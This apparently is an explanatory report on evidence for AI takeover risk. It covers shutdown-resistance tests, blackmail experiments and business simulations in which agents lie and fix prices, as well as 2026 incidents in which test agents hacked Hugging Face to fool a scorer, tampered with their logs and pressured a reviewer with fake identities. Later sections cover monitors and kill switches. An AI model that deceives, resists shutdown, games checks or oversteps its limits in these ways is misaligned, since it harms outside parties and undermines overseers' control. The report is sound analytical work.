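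Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, because they could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. In the tests reported in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the models stopped interfering with it.

This is a good reason not to read the original result as evidence of a survival drive. The behaviour is still a concern, because real instructions are often ambiguous, and an agent that puts its task ahead of an order to stop is difficult to control whatever the cause. But clearer instructions can fix confusion much more easily than they can fix a goal that conflicts with human control.

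### Lying and price-fixing for profit

The vending machine tests also show how far a model will go to reach a goal it has been given. Agents in the newer version are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers during its record performance.

In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Claude Opus 5 colluded with its rivals but came second, with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol, with $7,400.

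Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes behaviour that resembles instrumental convergence. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate prices. Nobody had specifically told the model to seek control over a competitor, but such control was useful for making money. The model also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and in other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

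But this is a very modest form of power-seeking that human businesses also practise, and an instruction to do whatever it takes encourages it. The agent might have behaved better if the instruction had mentioned the law. However, real customers will often give agents ambitious profit targets and may forget to list everything the agents shouldn't do.

Better-behaved agents may also earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of the deception that Andon Labs had found in them, but made less money. If honest agents usually earn less, companies will be tempted to choose dishonest ones. One model's results cannot establish that pattern, and Opus 4.8 also did worse on a test unrelated to running a shop, so something other than honesty may explain its lower earnings.

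### Contrived settings and hidden motives

Critics often object that the settings of these experiments are contrived. In the blackmail experiment, nearly all the text given to the model is about either its replacement or the affair. A model trained to continue text might produce blackmail because it is the likely next event in a story with these details. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that placing so much important information together might have influenced the results.

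Contrived tests can still find real faults, just as carmakers learn from staged crashes. Even if only one task in a million created a comparable dilemma, agents that carried out a billion tasks a year would face 1,000 of them. But the experiments do not show how often such dilemmas arise, so a blackmail rate of 96 percent is not a forecast for ordinary use.

Test results are also hard to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. In one version of the blackmail experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that tests can make a model seem safer than it is. But the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, so something else about the runs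 may have influenced both what the model wrote and what it did. The result still weakens the objection that models misbehave only because they know the situation is fictional.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and readily attributed human qualities to the animals. The paper argues that studies of AI often lack proper comparison conditions and describe models as though they had beliefs and desires.

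This criticism applies most to a single transcript in which a model appears to plot against its developers. It applies less to experiments that change one thing at a time and count the results over many runs, as Lynch and colleagues did. The shutdown experiments show that the criticism can be useful, because changing the instruction led to a simpler explanation than self-preservation.

The argument that an AI system could take over depends on the system having a stable tendency to resist human control. A model that resists shutdown when a prompt is worded one way, but accepts it when the wording changes, is less likely to follow a secret plan for months. It could still cause serious damage.

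### Training on stories about dangerous AI

Models learn from a lot of writing about AI, including fiction and research in which AI systems turn against people. They might misbehave in tests partly because they have learned that this is how an AI acts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small models from scratch on almost the same data. For one model, they added synthetic documents about misaligned AIs until these made up about 1 percent of the data. For another, they added the same proportion of documents about well-behaved AIs, and for a third, they removed most writing about AI.

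They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. Some questions drew on published writing about AI risk, including *AI 2027*. In one, the model had to decide whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself, as Agent-4 does in the scenario. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Training data | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
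|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| More about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| More about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model somewhat worse, but only on questions about situations the documents described. After post-training, that model made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, though Tice and colleagues found that some other ways of adding such documents did lasting harm. Training on documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger, beneficial effect, which extended to new situations. When researchers told the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

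These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to leading models working as agents. But they suggest that misaligned behaviour can come from imitation as well as from reasoning about what would help achieve a goal. Turner and colleagues' theorem about power-seeking does not cover imitation. An AI that imitates a fictional villain could be just as dangerous as one that works out that power is useful, but developers might be able to change its behaviour just by giving it different text to learn from.

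### What separate tests leave out

In most tests of dangerous abilities, nobody tries to stop the model. A model allowed ten attempts at a task can fail nine times without consequences, but a failed attempt on a real system might alert its defenders. If each attempt has a 7 percent chance of success, the model has about a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If defenders stop it after three attempts, the chance falls to about 20 percent. The chance would be lower still if they fixed the weakness after the first attempt.

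AI systems have faced their most persistent opponents so far while running real shops, and Claudius did badly against people who were mostly having fun. Claudius ran on 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But negotiating with a simulated supplier takes different skills from dealing with someone who has months to study the AI for weaknesses.

Short tests also miss problems that build up over time. If an agent had a 1 percent chance each day of making a mistake that ruined its plan, it would have a 99 percent chance of getting through one day but only a 16 percent chance of getting through 180 days. Agents can recover from many mistakes, as the AutoVend results show. Recovery would be harder if the plan were hidden, because one careless message could reveal it.

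An AI attempting a takeover would also need to use its abilities together, and using one can make it harder to use another. Earning money means dealing with banks, customers and tax authorities, all of whom might notice something odd. Recruiting people and making more copies of the AI also make a plan harder to keep secret. Multiplying scores from separate tests doesn't give the chance of succeeding at all of this, because the same model may be good at everything and each activity changes the difficulty of the others.

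The tests can also underestimate what AI could do. Researchers may not know how to get the best performance from a model, and a model that recognised that it was being tested might deliberately do badly. Most tests use one agent or a few, while a company may run many thousands. Results go out of date quickly too. The best average balance on the year-long vending test rose by nearly 40 percent between February and July 2026.

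## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computer systems and tried to deceive real people, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed these incidents, most of which happened during tests of the agents' hacking skills.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted a set of security tests. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95 percent of the agents involved in the incident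 ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the specified flaw cannot be used to obtain the secret text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

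Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a message asking for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others.

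The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out the secret text, but they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier, without the attack, by submitting the text they already had.

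They gained access to Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in total. They ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group. Others refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on a Hugging Face system, but did so after another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Some agents also tampered with the records of their actions, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people.

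Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and made the attack public on 16 July. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI found the agents after a security alert on 19 July, and staff connected them with the attack the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and says that the incident did not affect customer data.

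OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent first left a message for others on 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the response did not know agents had been using the system to communicate. New agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the tests restarting.

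OpenAI then quarantined the research model's weights, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What the outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. They therefore did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how agents later broke into the research cluster.

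OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol but did not pay them. It had the right to remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of the research model's training and use. The investigators could not run the research model themselves.

Three people could not read all the evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also warn that its summaries may overstate how well the agents coordinated and how innocent their reasoning was.

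The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. To check for missing data, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message board activity. There is no equally direct way to check the agents' motives, because models do not always write down everything that influences them.

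### Which steps towards a takeover the incident showed

Comparing the incident with the seven steps of a takeover argument gives a mixed result.

1. **A goal that conflicts with human control: in part.** The agents kept pursuing a passing score after recognising that their methods were unauthorised. But the goal came from the test, and they are not known to have opposed human control in general. Some did stop working on their own tasks and sought access and login details that might be useful to the group. This is a real, if limited, example of instrumental goals.
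2. **Abilities: shown for hacking and cooperation.** Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with much more time. The agents also made basic mistakes. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The incident did not test long-term strategy or political skill.
3. **Resources: in part.** The agents used other people's login details and computers, and pooled computing budgets that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They are not known to have sought independent resources, such as money or computers that would keep them running without OpenAI.
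4. **Avoiding or surviving shutdown: in part.** The agents used their second message board for 11 days before OpenAI's alert. However, they did not survive being switched off. New agents started that board after OpenAI had erased the first one, which suggests that the tendency lay in the model rather than in any saved plan. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents simply waited for it to return.
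5. **Getting ahead of rivals: not shown.** The agents had no rival AI system to overcome. The nearest thing to one was a few agents that took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.
6. **Defeating organised opposition: not shown.** Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI began stopping their runs once it had found them.
7. **Keeping control: not shown.** The agents briefly had administrator access to parts of two companies' systems, but are not known to have sought lasting control of anything.

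The incident is also evidence about whether copies of an AI would cooperate. Nearly all the agents on the message board joined the attack, as one would expect if copies with the same weights tend to make the same choices. But a few refused or resisted, so sharing weights did not guarantee agreement. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000, about 6 percent used it.

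### Other disclosures in 2026

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations across six runs. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

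The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It also tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed, a small example of an AI seeking resources for its task. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

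In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes to it, but the reviewer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

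| Tests | Runs with unauthorised actions | Runs reviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| UK AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 8% |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 3% |
| UK AISI, five other models | 0 | 44 | 0% |

AISI's percentage is about 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two figures can't be used to compare how dangerous the tests were because they measure different things. Anthropic searched a large and varied set of past tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, while AISI ran one kind of hacking challenge with internet access always available. Anthropic counted break-ins at outside organisations, while AISI counted any action beyond the limits of the test.

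AISI's cases were not independent either. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers linked all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The nine runs involving Mythos 5 were therefore not nine separate decisions to break the rules.

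AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) nevertheless says that the actions affected real people and organisations. Somebody had to examine the malicious code and deal with the fake identities, even though the attack failed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less serious actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude bypassed restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude also sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. These cases have little to do with seizing power, but they show that agents can overstep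 their limits without taking part in a large coordinated attack.

### A major warning or a failure of containment

Cotra treats the Hugging Face incident as a major warning and has described how a similar group of agents might take over an AI company. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". This reading has good support, since hundreds of agents worked together for days without human direction, and many carried on after recognising that they were doing something wrong. OpenAI also found that related behaviour, including complex cheating and unauthorised communication, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating.

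The security company Recorded Future instead sees a failure of containment and governance that provides little evidence about takeover. OpenAI's own findings support much of this view. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests, and calculated afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. People had also noticed warning signs in May but did not pass them on to those who could have acted.

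But poor containment explains how the agents got so far, not why they tried. Anthropic's own incidents are a reason to treat these questions separately. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed that the real internet was part of a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that claim about Claude's belief in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

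Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. But it found no coordination between agents, no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task. On these findings, the behaviour was an alignment problem but not an attempt to take control.

Making attacks 100 times less likely is valuable, but it may not be enough when a company runs many agents. Suppose that an agent with an impossible task has a 1 in 100 chance of attacking an outside system, and that safeguards reduce this to 1 in 10,000. If 20,000 such agents act independently, the chance that at least one will attack is still 86 percent. One agent can also change what others do. In July, a single request for help started a message board that drew in about 1,200 agents.

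Monitoring also has limits. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have overlooked what Mythos 5 did, because the model's written reasoning misled the monitor into treating real systems as part of a simulation. Other safeguards would have blocked the model's actions. Training may also help. In a simulated recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

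The two readings are compatible. The incidents are strong evidence that some agents will break rules to complete a task, and that companies were not ready for groups of agents that did so. They are much weaker evidence that agents would seek lasting power, or could keep it once people responded. The main disagreement is about how well safeguards will work as agents become more capable. An incident in which the most important safeguards were switched off cannot settle that.

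### Why incidents are hard to generalise from

An incident is published only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and decides to disclose it, so published incidents are not a random sample. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third. An agent that hid its activity well would be less likely to appear in reports, so the known cases may make agents seem clumsier than they are. They may also make agents seem more dangerous than they are, because the many runs without incident attract little attention.

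Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty even when the number of runs is known. The five other models in AISI's tests took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but a true rate of 6.6 percent per run would still produce no cases about 1 time in 20. Even Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could have missed serious incidents, because automated filters selected the roughly 2 percent that Claude reviewed more closely.

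The settings were also unusual. Most of the agents were told to hack something, and many faced tasks that they could not complete as intended. Ordinary customers seldom combine the two. The testers also left out the usual safeguards because they wanted to measure what the models could do. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in everyday work. However, AI companies use their newest models internally before release, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers face, so the results may be a better guide to what could happen inside those companies.

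AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were affecting the real world. If an agent thinks that a target is simulated, attacking it may show poor judgement rather than willingness to cause harm. But Anthropic's rerun of Mythos 5 shows that an agent's stated belief is not enough to determine which of these explains an attack, and such experiments require access to the model, which outsiders rarely have. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and according to OpenAI, by then its own researchers could not either.

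Outsiders cannot check some conclusions because of redactions. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it gave less detail about each case. OpenAI redacted information about the training and use of the model that drove the attack. That information could help show whether the behaviour came from one unusual model or from training methods that other companies share.

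## Expert studies and surveys: could people stop it?

People ended the 2026 incidents by locking the agents out or stopping their runs. Researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, have studied whether people could also stop a much more capable AI.

### What an AI would need to cause extinction

In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove this by analysing how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They did not examine whether an AI would try to cause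 extinction.

Killing almost everyone would not be enough. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that a nuclear war started by an AI would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, though they thought either would be immensely hard to carry out. They also found four things an AI would need:

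1. **The objective of causing extinction.**
2. **Control of the physical systems that create the threat.**
3. **The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.**
4. **The ability to keep going without people to support it,** because it would have to finish the job after society collapsed.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but found it plausible that someone could create one with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

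The first requirement may be too strict. An AI could cause extinction without aiming to, by using up resources people need. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider such unintended harm the main danger. Vermeer replies in effect that none of the scenarios his team studied could happen by accident, but the team studied only three dangers.

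A takeover would also be easier than extinction, because being spread across the world helps humanity survive but does little to keep it in control of its future. The other three requirements also apply to most takeovers, which makes RAND's finding that an AI would need all of them at once useful here. The study covers rival AIs and governments fighting back in less detail.

### Last-resort ways to counter a rogue AI

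Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes a much worse situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer considers three responses with global reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

| Response | Purpose | Main cost | Main limit |
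|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics the AI needs | Damage to power, communications and computers, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Nobody knows how much equipment would fail |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating | Disruption of finance, public safety and the armed forces | The internet has too many alternative routes |
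| Specialised defensive AI | Compete with the rogue AI for computers, or delete it | People might lose control of the defensive AI too | Nobody has built it |

Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions look like the least attractive option. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Buildings would shield many computers. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, the pulses might also hurt people's ability to fight more than they hurt the AI.

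Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch. More than 1,000 exchange points connect its networks, as do satellites and private links, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet.

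Vermeer thinks defensive AI is relatively more likely to work, but calls it highly speculative. A tightly restricted defensive AI might be too weak to beat an unrestricted rogue AI, while a loosely restricted one could go rogue itself. Its main advantage would be compute, since defenders could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find scattered machines. It would lose that advantage if the rogue AI was already running in an AI company's data centres, as in Cotra's account of a takeover.

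Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective, so preventing a crisis is essential and governments should plan together before one occurs. This pessimistic conclusion follows partly from the paper's assumptions and scope. The paper assumes an AI that can probably function without human maintenance, and it deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer expects local measures to work better when people can identify specific targets. The paper is therefore good evidence against relying on a last-minute rescue, but much weaker evidence that people would fail if they acted early.

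*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a 2024 analysis by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, is one source for the scenario in which an AI spreads over the internet. Since then, AI agents have copied themselves from computer to computer in an undefended test network, and researchers have paid more attention to AIs that stay inside the company that made them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of whether AIs could start rogue deployments inside AI companies. They might do so because training rewards models for solving problems by any means available, and METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

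Who would have to stop an AI depends on whether it has escaped. Removing an escaped AI may require many companies and governments to cooperate, although the AI would have to find its own compute. An AI still inside a company already has excellent computers, but that company alone could switch it off if its staff noticed in time and were willing.

### What favours the defenders

People own and maintain the data centres, chips and power stations that AI needs. A large data centre is hard to hide and cannot be moved quickly. An AI that moved from one to smaller computers would probably have to run fewer copies of itself or run them more slowly.

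Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a country could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Early detection could matter more than any particular weapon or tool. If a rogue AI doubled its number of copies every week, defenders would face four times as many copies after two weeks and 256 times as many after eight. To make the number fall, they would have to remove more than half of the copies each week. If copies took three months to double, an eight-week delay would matter much less.

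Defenders could also strengthen likely targets in advance, with AI's help. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is more hopeful than Vermeer's, and quotes its view that people can design "practical safeguards" to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. Such defences would also work equally well against a person who used an obedient AI to attack. Like the defences Buterin proposes, they would have to be in place before a hostile AI could interfere with them.

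### What weakens them

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug, because a superintelligence could spread copies of itself, hold critical systems hostage or persuade people to leave it running. They conclude that people's only chance to stop it would come before it became superintelligent. This argument is persuasive if the AI is as far ahead of people as they assume. It doesn't apply to a system that is excellent at hacking but poor at strategy, and the first AI to attempt a takeover might be like that.

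Companies are trying to build better ways to shut down AI systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Rep. Lieu's office responded to the July incidents by calling for a kill switch in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). To use one effectively, however, people would need to recognize when a system should be shut down.

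OpenAI was slow to notice or disclose several AI incidents in 2026. It took more than a week to notice the agents that attacked Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that OpenAI agents had also made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June. The agents used the edits to share answers and ways around restrictions. Outside researchers revealed this in September. A week later, OpenAI confirmed an attack on the software service RubyGems that had taken place two months before the one on Hugging Face. Late detection and late disclosure both delay defenders elsewhere.

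Officials might disagree about who was responsible for an attack by AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who or what had carried out the attack, because the answer would shape the international response. If officials blamed a foreign government, they might retaliate against a country whose help they needed.

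Rivalry between countries makes cooperation even harder. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's AI project that seemed harmless. A government that saw another country losing control of an AI might therefore have few ways to intervene, unless the two already had an agreement.

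People may also be reluctant to switch off an AI that earns money or that hospitals, banks and armies depend on. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and called it "reckless" that the company had kept testing after finding that the test environment was compromised. But once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quarantined the model responsible and put its largest planned training run on hold. The quarantined model was a research model, though, and did not have millions of customers relying on it.

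### Calls to pace or pause development

If a late response is likely to fail, people have a reason to slow AI down while they can still control it. A slower pace would give them longer to build defences and to notice problems in one generation of models before training the next. In 2026, this idea gained support from people who build the systems:

- **28 July:** 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".
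- **3 September:** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator set safety rules.
- **12 September:** Amodei argued in an essay that AI companies must slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

80,000 Hours also reports a YouGov poll, published two days after Amodei's essay, in which half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

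Supporters of pacing kept competing. Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* quotes an Anthropic statement in favour of "coordinated pacing" through a lawful and verifiable mechanism. Anthropic released new models the next day, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after that. A company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, so these releases aren't necessarily hypocritical. But they show why agreement in principle has had limited effect without a way to check that everyone is complying.

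In early 2025, 24 American specialists assessed 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. The specialists were not optimistic about most of the measures, and became more sceptical from one round to the next. The incidents of 2026 may have changed some of their minds.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This objection applies more to a permanent halt than to a slowdown, which would only delay the benefits.

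### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The largest survey on the subject, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, comes from the research group AI Impacts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They put three versions of a question about catastrophe to different groups of participants. One asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another gave "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the third asked about the next 100 years.

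The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting near-term events. Participants made forecasts, debated them for months and could revise them. The institute defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 5% |
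| AI researchers | The same, from inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers | The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The researchers' answers varied widely. Their mean answers to the three questions were between 14 and 19 percent, well above the medians, because some researchers gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

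The medians are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control cannot be more likely than one from AI advances in general. Yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, but the groups were large, and the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Such a large effect from wording is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

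Another weakness of the tournament is that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Each gave less than a 10 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. Forecasters who expected less capable AI would naturally have seen less danger in it, though faster progress does not by itself make extinction likely.

Months of debate did little to reduce the disagreement between participants. The institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and published the results in 2024. Both groups were well informed and had read each other's arguments, but after weeks of discussion the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent among the worried and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

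Most of these survey questions ask about the outcome, not the steps leading to it, so two people can give the same answer for different reasons. One person might give a 5 percent chance of catastrophe because they think misaligned AI is 50 percent likely and would defeat humanity one time in ten. Another might also say 5 percent because they think misaligned AI is 10 percent likely but would win half the time. The second person has more confidence in AI training but less in human defences.

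A few survey questions come closer to addressing a single step in the argument. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That result is relevant to whether AIs would try to gain power, but not to whether they could keep it. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of how armies, power companies or governments would respond, so RAND's studies are more useful on that question.

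### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began the first by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems controlling Earth as humans do today. He said anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

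News reports and interviews gave several figures, which are easy to confuse:

- **About 10 percent** is his estimate of the chance of a takeover in the next year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- **Near 50 percent** is his estimate for the next three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, as EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) explains.
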